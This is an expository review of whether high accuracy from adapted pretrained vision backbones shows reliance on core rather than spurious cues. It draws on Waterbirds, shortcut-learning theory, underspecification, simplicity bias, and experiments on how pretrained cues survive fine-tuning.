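# Whether High Accuracy from a Pretrained Vision Backbone Shows That a Model Uses the Right Cues

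## What a pretrained backbone is, and what it means to use the right cue

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as a type of bird or a diagnosis. Most developers now build one by taking a network already trained on a very large image collection and adapting it to their task with a much smaller set of labelled pictures. The reused part of the network is called the backbone. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a small classifier on top uses them to predict the label.

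Developers usually judge an adapted backbone by its in-distribution accuracy, the share of right answers on held-out images from the same source as the training images. Adapted backbones often score very well. But a model can label a duck correctly because of the duck's bill or because of the lake behind it, and both answers add the same amount to the score. To decide whether a high score is still evidence that the model uses the bill, one needs to know where the features come from and to define "using" a cue in a way that an experiment can check.

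### How pretraining works

During pretraining, current vision backbones learn from labels that people assigned to images, from captions that accompanied the images, or from the images alone. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes the history of all three approaches.

Most pretraining with labels uses ImageNet-1k, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, the network outputs a probability for every class, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct one by lowering the cross-entropy loss (the average negative logarithm of that probability). Developers then drop the final layer and keep the rest as a backbone. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes this approach as conventional and still widely used, but notes that class labels capture only a narrow part of what a natural image contains. A current example is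 ViT-5, a family of vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a grid of small patches. *ViT-5* (2026) reports that the large version, trained only on ImageNet-1k, classifies 86.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 85.4% for the previous best vision transformer.

Pretraining with captions uses two networks, one for images and one for text. Training pulls the outputs for a photograph and its own caption together and pushes the outputs for mismatched pairs apart. CLIP, an earlier model, learns to pick the right caption for each image from all the captions in a batch. SigLIP 2, a Google model from 2025, instead learns to judge separately whether each image and caption match. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) gives the formulas for this difference. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) reports 40 billion image-text examples for an image network of about 400 million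 parameters. A caption may name the lake as well as the duck, so such training probably produces features for both.

A backbone can be pretrained on images alone by training it to produce consistent features for several altered copies of the same picture. *How many labels do you need?* (2026), a study of marine species recognition, describes DINOv2 this way. Nothing in this procedure marks the bird in a picture as more important than the water. The current example is DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, which Meta published in August 2025 and whose largest version has 7 billion parameters. Siméoni and colleagues present it as one backbone for many tasks and report state-of-the-art object detection without further training of the backbone.

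None of these procedures involves the later task. A pretrained backbone has features for objects, textures, scenery and much else, so the developer's own labelled images have to determine which of them the model uses for that task.

### Two ways of adapting a backbone

With a frozen backbone, the developer leaves all pretrained weights as they are and trains only a new last layer. Researchers call this a linear probe. When there are two classes, the last layer computes a score

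s = w·f + b,

where f is the list of features, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. A positive score gives one label and a negative score the other. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) the procedure takes two steps: the researchers pass every image through the backbone and save the features to disk, then fit a logistic regression to the saved numbers. This is cheap enough to allow wide comparisons. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), for instance, covers 24 frozen backbones on the task of telling a live face from an imitation held up to the camera.

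In full fine-tuning, the developer also replaces the last layer, but then continues training all the network's weights on the new task. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, call fine-tuning from a pretrained model the standard workflow of modern machine learning. It remains common in medicine. For example, *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model Is Available?* (2026) starts five networks from ImageNet weights and trains them on chest X-rays. Developers can also limit how much fine-tuning changes parts of the network. The same study uses a smaller learning rate for the earlier layers when it fine-tunes a backbone pretrained on X-rays, so that these layers stay closer to their pretrained state.

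Whether the backbone is frozen or fine-tuned affects which cues a model can use. A last layer trained on a frozen backbone can only reweight the features it receives, so if these lack the relevant detail, the model has to rely on other cues. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports this problem in radiology. To check that the signal was present in the pixels, the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, from end to end. Full fine-tuning can build the missing features, but it can also strengthen features for a scanner or a background if these correlate with the label in the training images.

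### Core and spurious cues in the Waterbirds dataset

The Waterbirds dataset has become a common test case for this problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs from one existing collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another, showing either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

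The bird is the core cue here, the part of the image that defines the label. The background is a spurious cue: it goes with the label in the training data without defining it, and it may stop doing so when the model is in use. A group consists of the images that share one label and one value of the spurious cue, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Images in which the background points to the wrong label are conflict images. LaBonte and colleagues list the size of every group:

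| Group | Background agrees with label | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | yes | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbirds on water | no | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds on land | no | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | yes | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Only 240 of the 4,795 training images are conflict images, and 56 of those show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because a handful of test images would not have given a stable accuracy for the rare groups.

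Suppose a model ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever it detected water. It would be right on 95% of images mixed in the training proportions, but always wrong on both conflict groups. Average accuracy doesn't show this failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Their average weights each group by its share of the training set, so it represents in-distribution accuracy even though the test set is balanced. The model must have used the bird to some extent, because a rule based on the background alone would score zero in the worst group, but the background still greatly reduced its accuracy there.

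The models trained for a single pass through the data give a more informative comparison. One was trained to minimise the average error, as is usual, and reached 93.8% accuracy on average but 6.7% in the worst group. The other was trained with group DRO, which minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst at the time, and reached 93.2% on average and 86.0% in the worst group. Judged only by average accuracy, the two models look nearly equal and the first looks slightly better, even though it fails on almost every image in its worst group.

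*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that Waterbirds mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. Most researchers still use the uncorrected labels so that their results stay comparable. A difference of a few points in worst-group accuracy should therefore not carry much weight, but a gap of 79 points should.

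Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that uses the same birds as its running example, notes that if the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant cue and the bird the spurious one. The survey also distinguishes spurious cues that exist in the world, such as water, where waterbirds spend more time, from those that come from how people collected the data, such as a signature if one photographer took and signed all the waterbird pictures. Collecting more data from the same source does not remove either kind.

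### Shortcuts

A model that relies on a spurious cue follows a shortcut, a decision rule that works on ordinary test images but fails when the cue no longer predicts the label. This is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early-1900s Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. The horse was reacting to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps approached the right number.

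*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of the problem in neural networks. It sorts decision rules by how widely they generalise. Some rules do not fit the training images. Others fit them but fail on new images from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on both but fail on images that differ systematically from the training data, where the rule the developer intended would still work. For example, a network may recognise cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach.

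In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they placed the shapes without regard to that arrangement, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the training data singles out shape, even though people find it the obvious answer. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have used the location shortcut. Borrowing a rule from animal psychology, they recommend not crediting a model with a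 high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score just as well.

### Three meanings of "attends to"

People often ask what a model "attends to". This can mean the attention weights inside a transformer, the region an attribution map marks, or the cues the model relies on, and these can differ for the same model and image.

A transformer represents each image patch as a token, which is a list of numbers. Each layer updates every token with information from the others, and the attention weights determine how much comes from each. DINO models add a separate token that gathers information about the whole image, as *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) explains. SigLIP 2 has no such token and instead ends by computing a weighted summary of the patch tokens, of which there are 196 in the version that *Modernising the Compressed-Domain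 Video Captioner* (2026) uses.

A heat map of these weights does not reliably show why the model gave its answer, because the tokens exchange information many times before the final summary. A token at the position of a water patch may hold information about the entire scene. *RADIO1D* (2026) tested how well ImageNet pictures could be classified from one SigLIP 2 token at a time and found three tokens that stood out as summaries of the whole image. A large weight on one of them would reveal little about the patch at its position. Many networks also have no attention weights to inspect, including the ResNet-50 that was misled by the background in the Waterbirds experiments.

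An attribution map uses a stated rule to score how much each region of an image contributed to one prediction. Attribution maps can be made for networks of any design, but what they show depends on the rule.

A model relies on a cue if changing only that cue changes its prediction. To test this on Waterbirds, one can replace the lake behind a waterbird with a forest, leave the bird unchanged, and check whether the model's answer switches from "waterbird" to "landbird". The share of images on which it switches measures how much the model relies on the background. Pfungst did the same kind of test when he blocked the horse's view of the questioner and kept the questions the same.

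Whether a model uses the right cues is a question about reliance, because the worry is what happens when conditions change, as with a new hospital, a different camera, or a duck on a lawn. Reliance describes how the prediction responds to such a change. A heat map centred on the bird is reassuring only to the extent that it predicts the answer will stay the same against a new background, and this has to be checked. Worst-group accuracy is closer to a measure of reliance because it includes images where the cue and the label disagree. It is still indirect, because a group can also have low accuracy for other reasons, such as wrong labels.

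### Encoding a cue and relying on it

A backbone encodes a cue if one can read the cue out of its features, for example by training a linear probe to tell water from land. The model may not rely on that cue for its prediction, as the formula for the last layer shows. Let f be the features of a duck on a lake, with score w·f + b. Replacing the lake with a forest changes the features to f + d and the score to w·f + w·d + b. The backbone encodes the background if shifts like d are regular enough for some linear classifier to detect. The model relies on the background if w·d is large enough to change the sign of the score. When the weights w are close to zero in the directions the background moves the features, w·d is small however clearly the backbone encodes the background.

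A model can also encode a core cue but make too little use of it. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and obtained a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, somewhat higher than Sagawa and colleagues reported for the same type of network. They then retrained only the last layer, on held-out images with equal numbers from all four groups, and worst-group accuracy rose to 91.1%. The backbone's features had not changed, so they must already have contained the information about the birds when the original classifier was getting nearly a third of its worst group wrong.

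## Theory: what an accuracy figure can and cannot imply about cues

A high average accuracy limits how badly a model can do on images where a spurious cue points to the wrong label. This limit is arithmetic, so it holds for any backbone or training method. It is useful only when the accuracy is clearly higher than the share of images in which the cue and the label agree.

### A lower bound for conflict images

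Suppose a spurious cue agrees with the label in a share r of the test images, so that the remaining 1 − r are conflict images. Let a be the overall accuracy, a₁ the accuracy on the images where cue and label agree, and a₂ the accuracy on the conflict images. Then

a = r·a₁ + (1 − r)·a₂.

Since a₁ cannot exceed 1, the smallest a₂ that fits the overall figure comes from setting a₁ to 1:

a₂ ≥ (a − r)/(1 − r).

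This is the case in which every mistake falls on a conflict image. For a cue that agrees with the label in 95% of images, the bound gives:

| Overall accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy on conflict images |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0% |
| 97% | 40% |
| 99% | 80% |

If the cue conflicts with the label in 50 of 1,000 test images, a model with 97% accuracy makes 30 mistakes and must therefore get at least 20 of those 50 images right. This minimum depends heavily on how often the cue agrees with the label. If they agreed in 99% of images, a model with 99% accuracy could get every conflict image wrong. If they agreed in all of them, there would be no conflict images, and we couldn't tell even from a perfect score whether the model relied on the cue.

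A rule that uses only the background cannot score above r on data like these, so a higher accuracy rules out sole reliance on the background. It doesn't show that the rest of the accuracy comes from the bird. For example, suppose bird photographs contain three spurious cues: the background, a photographer's signature and a colour tint from the camera. Each agrees with the label in 95% of images, and they fail independently. A model that takes a majority vote among them is right in 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3% of images without using the bird at all. A developer who had listed only the background would calculate a guaranteed accuracy of about 86% on conflict images. The guarantee would hold, because the signature and the tint are usually still correct when the background is wrong. But if a new photographer with a new camera made those two cues each right only half the time, accuracy would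 fall to 72.5%.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) contains a theorem that if a task has a core cue and a model's accuracy is imperfect, some shortcut feature must exist. The theorem doesn't identify the feature, so a developer still has to find candidates to test.

On Waterbirds, the bound can come close to measured accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues reported an average that follows the training proportions, so r = 0.95 applies. Their ordinarily fine-tuned ResNet-50 averaged 97.3%, which guarantees at least 46% accuracy on the conflict images, and it scored 60.0% in its worst group. When they trained the same network with a much stronger penalty on large weights, it averaged 95.7%, which guarantees at least 14%, and it scored 21.3% in its worst group.

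The bound applies to the conflict images as a whole, so accuracy on a single group of them can fall below it. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. A model could misclassify all of them and still average 98.8% on images with the same group proportions, so an average of 97.3% does not guarantee any accuracy on that group.

A reader also has to know how the researchers weighted the average. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) gives all four Waterbirds groups equal weight. Half of the weight then falls on conflict images, so r is 0.5 and an average of 97.3% would guarantee 94.6% accuracy on them. The same average would be weaker evidence if conflict images had a much smaller share of the weight.

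### Underspecification

Many decision rules can produce the same accuracy, and the training procedure may not favor the one the developer wants. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may behave very differently under distribution shift.

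In a simple epidemic model, for example, infections early in an outbreak grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. Many pairs of values fit the counts equally well, yet their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. The pair a fitting program returns depends on its starting values.

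To look for the same problem in vision, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and other random choices. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from the same weights, which had been pretrained on about 300 million images. They tested all the models on corrupted copies of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

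| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, a ResNet-50 two standard deviations below the mean would get about 15% right and one two standard deviations above it would get about 25%, although their ordinary test accuracy would be almost the same. Ordinary test accuracy was also a poor predictor of which run would do best on the corrupted images. The BiT results are the most relevant to adapted backbones, because all 30 runs started from the same pretrained weights and still performed differently. Larger-scale pretraining raised accuracy on every test but did not remove the differences between runs.

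These tests show that the models differ, but they don't identify the cues responsible, since pixelation damages the whole image. Another experiment in the same study comes closer to measuring a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. They measured how strongly the models' associations between professions and gender correlated with US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, while their scores on the sentence task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

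Medical models built on pretrained backbones show smaller effects. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random initialisation used in fine-tuning. The copies differed more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. They found a similar sign of instability for one skin type in a skin-condition classifier, but they call that analysis exploratory.

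A single good run is therefore weak evidence about the next run of the same procedure. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies this to comparisons between medical imaging models. It adds the variation between seeds to the usual statistical test and finds, in preliminary simulations, that a claim that one model is better then needs stronger evidence.

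### Simplicity bias

Training consistently favours some cues over others, so whether a model learns useful or harmful cues does not depend only on the random seed. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules before complex ones.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could measure each cue's simplicity exactly, by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that cue alone. Their simplest cue is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separates the classes. In their complex cues, the classes alternate across five or seven bands, which takes four or six thresholds. To measure how much a model relied on a cue, they shuffled that cue's values across the examples, which broke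 its connection with the label and left the other cues intact.

When every cue predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied only on the simplest one. Shuffling that cue reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex cues left it unchanged, even when there were 249 complex cues and only one simple one. The networks could learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the researchers removed the simple cue.

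Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with images. They placed handwritten digits above photographs, with a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, used only the digit. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained with only the vehicles as a cue.

In a further test, the simple cue predicted the label in only 95% of cases, while each complex cue still predicted it perfectly. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data and fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple cue. The bound guarantees nothing in this case, and the networks relied on the simple cue alone. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not change this. A rule that used a complex cue would have scored higher even on ordinary test data, but none of these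 runs learned one, so choosing the most accurate model among them would not have found it.

Shah and colleagues also proved that ordinary training of a network with one hidden layer puts nearly all the useful weight on the simple cue, even when a three-band cue is equally predictive. But their datasets are artificial, and they only conjecture that the result extends to natural images. A lake is not obviously a simpler pattern than a duck, so applying the idea to photographs requires another explanation of what makes a cue easy to use.

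### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity from its availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the cue indicates the correct label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. In a bird photo, a large, uniform background may be highly available because it fills much of the picture, even when the bird predicts the label better.

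In their main experiments, Hermann and colleagues used examples with two hidden values, one for the core cue and one for the shortcut. They mixed both into a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution. Because the two values are correlated, even the most accurate possible classifier should use the shortcut to some degree. They therefore measured shortcut bias, which is how much more a network relies on the shortcut than that classifier does, on a scale from −1 to 1.

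When both cues were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the one that was more available. If it was available enough, they relied on it even when it predicted the label less well than the core cue. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with nonlinear units, which almost all image networks use, than in linear networks.

A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gives a rule for the trade-off between a cue's predictivity and its availability. It uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats training a wide network as regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. For ReLU units, the most common nonlinear kind, the prediction is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a·μ, where a is the cue's availability and μ rises with its predictivity. For example, μ is about 1.28 for a cue that is right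 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the prediction is more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue is about 1.24 times as available. The result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size, because the derivation uses several approximations and the difference in sensitivity appears only in a ninth-order term.

Hermann and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. The network over-relied on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive than the smaller shape's. When they raised the background's predictivity in images sampled from Waterbirds and kept the bird's at 99%, accuracy on conflict images fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy, which suggests that availability was part of the cause.

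For a pretrained network, a cue's availability also depends on what the network already encodes. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks given two equally predictive cues tended to rely on the one that a linear probe could decode more easily before training. Adaptation starts from the pretrained network, so two backbones could lead to different shortcuts on the same labelled images.

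### Whether more data or longer training helps

Later theory supports the early advantage of simple cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a network learns the spurious cue faster at the start of training:

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ,

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core cues in the input and α measures how often the spurious cue goes with the label. At α = 0.95, the spurious cue needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core cue.

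*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies two-layer networks without the kernel approximation. The core cue is an "exclusive or", which depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input predicts it alone. The spurious cue is linear. An amount of data that is enough to learn the core cue by itself is too little when the spurious cue is also present.

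A network that favors a spurious cue early in training can still learn the core cue later. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on strings of +1s and −1s in which the core cue always gave the right label and a simpler, spurious cue usually agreed with it. The networks learned the core cue more slowly when the spurious cue was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. But they eventually learned the core cue perfectly, even when the two cues agreed in 99% of examples. They also kept the spurious cue in their features.

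This result seems to conflict with the finding by Shah and colleagues that networks never learned the better cue. The supply of data may explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues used fresh examples at every step, so new exceptions to the shortcut kept appearing and the network could not memorise them. Shah and colleagues used a fixed training set, and their networks reached 98% to 100% accuracy on it but stayed near 95% on test data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that large networks may memorise the examples that contradict a shortcut instead of learning the core cue. A result on Waterbirds fits this account. The ResNet-50 with 60.0% accuracy on its worst test group had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land.

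*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains the role of data in terms of description length. In this theory, a learner minimizes the bits needed to describe its rule plus the bits needed to correct the labels the rule gets wrong. A shortcut has a short description, but its exceptions take more bits as the dataset grows. If 5% of images are exceptions, they add about 0.29 bits per image, or roughly 1,370 bits for a training set the size of Waterbirds. A perfect rule based on the bird is then preferred only if its description is less than 1,370 bits longer than the shortcut's. The paper reports that neural networks followed the predicted sequence of cues on a partly synthetic benchmark. In the theory, more data can also do harm by making a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

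More training data discourages a shortcut only if it contains enough exceptions to it. If every waterbird in the training images appears against water and every landbird against land, a model that relies on the background would also classify another million such images correctly.

None of this work lets a developer predict from a photograph which cue a model will use. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed definition of "simple". They have measured it by the number of linear pieces, the learning time, and how easily a probe can read the cue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of availability for realistic datasets, based on how well the labels a cue would assign match the patterns a network learns fastest. To use it, someone must already have thought of the cue and marked it in the images.

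### When context is legitimate evidence

One objection to this line of research is that context is often informative, and people use it too. A birdwatcher who sees an indistinct shape on a lake will reasonably think of a duck before a woodpecker. If the connection between cue and label is stable, a model that ignores the cue loses accuracy. Hermann and colleagues partly accept this objection, because they count reliance on a cue as bias only when it exceeds the optimal amount.

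The reply is that whether a cue is right depends on the task and on the changes expected in use. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, a case that tests both positions. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous. They may have based that judgement partly on information missing from the photograph, in which case the most accurate model for those images has to use the ink.

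The objection holds if the task is to sort archived photographs from the same clinics. The ink is informative, the same marking practice applies to every picture, and a human reader would be foolish to ignore the ink.

Now suppose a clinic wants the model to help a doctor decide whether a lesion is suspicious, before anyone has marked it with ink. Say, for illustration, that 95% of cancerous lesions and 5% of harmless ones in the training images had ink, and that the ink was otherwise unrelated to how the lesion looked. Suppose also that the new lesion's appearance alone gives odds of 4 to 1 for cancer, a probability of 80%. A model that combined the evidence correctly for its training data would count the missing ink as evidence against cancer and divide the odds by 19, which lowers the probability to 17%. That estimate would be right for the training images but dangerously low in the clinic,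 where the ink is missing only because nobody has marked the lesion yet.

The objection therefore holds only if the cue will still predict the label when the model is used, and held-out images from the archive cannot establish that. Removing a spurious cue can also lower held-out accuracy. A skin model that ignores ink should score lower on the archive, but the lower score better estimates what the model can do for a doctor who has not yet examined the patient. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such structural conflicts, where no model can have both the best held-out accuracy and the desired behaviour, from underspecification, where a model could have both but training may not select it.

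The labelled images do not contain information about intended use, so someone has to supply it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no method can remove shortcuts without prior assumptions about the data. Their method assumes that spurious cues are easier to learn than the real task. This assumption is plausible for ink on skin, but it would fail for a task whose core cue was easier to learn than the spurious ones.

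## Transfer experiments: what a model keeps from pretraining

The shortcuts described so far come from the developer's own labelled images. A pretrained backbone can bring in others from images the developer has never seen. A developer who balances the backgrounds in a small bird dataset may still get a model that responds to a pattern learned from ImageNet. To study this, researchers take networks with different starting weights, adapt them to the same task, and compare the results.

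### Reused features and well-scaled weights

Pretraining gives a network features, such as detectors for edges or fur, and leaves the weights in each layer at a scale that makes further training fast. Both can help a fine-tuned model outperform one trained from random weights, but only reused features could carry a cue from the pretraining images to the new task.

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) separated the two effects with a method they call Mean Var. For each layer, they drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights, which keeps the scale but destroys the features. They trained a ResNet-50 on retinal photographs to detect diabetic eye disease and measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen eye without the disease.

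| Training images | Random weights | Mean Var | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | – | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| about 250,000 | 96.4% | – | 96.7% |

With 10,000 images, pretraining raised AUC by 1.5 points, and the scale of the weights alone accounted for 1.1 of them. With 100,000 images, the starting weights made little difference. A network about one twentieth the size of a ResNet-50 reached 95.8% on the full dataset with or without pretraining.

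Raghu and colleagues also copied only some of the pretrained layers and started the rest from random weights. Copying the first layer gave the largest single gain in training speed. They got the same effect by replacing that layer with hand-designed Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that respond to edges at a given angle. They concluded that meaningful reuse happens mostly in the lowest two stages of the network, where the features are too simple to represent a particular object or scene.

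Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that networks reused more features when the new images resembled the pretraining images. They adapted ImageNet networks to photographs, clip art, quick line drawings and chest X-rays. For some of these tasks, they also cut each image into square blocks and shuffled them, which breaks up objects but leaves the pixel values unchanged. On photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as one would expect if the networks had been reusing visual features. On line drawings it did not shrink in this way, so something other than those features was helping. Pretrained networks also kept learning quickly on shuffled images, while networks with random starting weights slowed sharply.

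In the same study, two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights shared more of their mistakes than two trained from scratch, and their features were far more alike. On chest X-rays, the similarity of features in the second of the ResNet-50's four main stages, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.61 for two fine-tuned networks and 0.0004 for two trained from scratch. A developer who fine-tunes one backbone five times and gets the same answer from all five therefore has less independent evidence than it seems. The fine-tuned models are not identical, though, as the BiT runs of D'Amour and colleagues showed.

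Later work on medical images gives feature reuse a larger role than Raghu and colleagues did. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) reports that pretrained weights stayed close to their starting values during fine-tuning, especially on the tasks where pretraining helped most. In a ResNet-50, the features changed mainly in the final layers. With more training data, adaptation began in earlier layers. This may partly explain the earlier result, since Raghu and colleagues had about 250,000 retinal photographs, far more images than most medical datasets contain.

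Individual features can also survive in a changed form. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) follows single units of a network pretrained on ImageNet as it is fine-tuned on celebrity faces. Most of the face features in the higher layers were new, but some face detectors in the middle layers had developed directly from ImageNet detectors. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) found that the first dataset still affected a network's performance after extensive fine-tuning on a second one.

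Most of these measurements average over a whole layer, while a shortcut may need only one direction in the features. A network could therefore change a great deal during fine-tuning and still respond to the shortcut cue. To check for this, researchers have to know which cue to look for, and the simplest way to know is to plant one in the data themselves.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a cue in place

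*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) begins with an exactly solvable case, a linear classifier that computes its score directly from the pixel values, s = w·x, and has weights w₀ after pretraining. Adding a pattern v to any image changes the score by w₀·v, so the classifier is biased towards v if w₀·v is large.

Now fine-tune the classifier on n target images. For an image x with label y (0 or 1), the gradient of the loss is

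∇ℓ = (σ(w·x) − y)·x,

where σ converts the score to a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, so each training step adds some multiple of an image to the weights. After any number of steps,

w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

for some numbers c₁ to cₙ. If the pattern v is at right angles to every target image, then xᵢ·v = 0 for all of them, and w·v = w₀·v. The classifier responds to the pattern exactly as strongly as it did before.

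For example, suppose every target image is black (pixel value zero) in one corner. Fine-tuning never changes the weights on those pixels. If a yellow square in that corner raised the pretrained classifier's score for "dog", it still does so after fine-tuning. A small dataset leaves the weights unchanged in many directions. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 1,000 target images leave at least 149,528 independent directions in which the weights cannot change.

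Training for longer doesn't help, and neither does reaching zero error on the target images. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the held-out images have the same black corner.

Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would eventually weaken the inherited response, but it has very little effect in a short run. With the settings Salman and colleagues used in one experiment, on 970 images of cats and dogs, it would shrink the weights of such a classifier by well under 1%.

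The derivation does not carry over exactly to deep networks. The updates to each layer's weights still lie in the span of that layer's inputs, but in a convolutional network those inputs are small patches of the image, and even a few images can supply enough patches to span every direction. The linear case shows how a cue could survive fine-tuning, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens in real networks.

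### Planted and natural cues that survived

In their first experiments, Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on these images and adapted it to other datasets without the squares. Then they added the square to test images and measured how many correctly classified images became misclassified. A square can cause mistakes just by covering part of the picture, so they ran the same test on a network pretrained on clean images.

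The network pretrained on marked dogs made more of these mistakes on every target dataset. The effect was clear with a frozen backbone and smaller after full fine-tuning. Other network designs also kept the cue with a frozen backbone, but after full fine-tuning the cue affected them less than it affected the ResNet-18. Marking more of the dog pictures made the pretrained network more sensitive to the square, but didn't consistently have the same effect on the adapted models. A developer therefore can't assume a cue is harmless because it was rare in pretraining.

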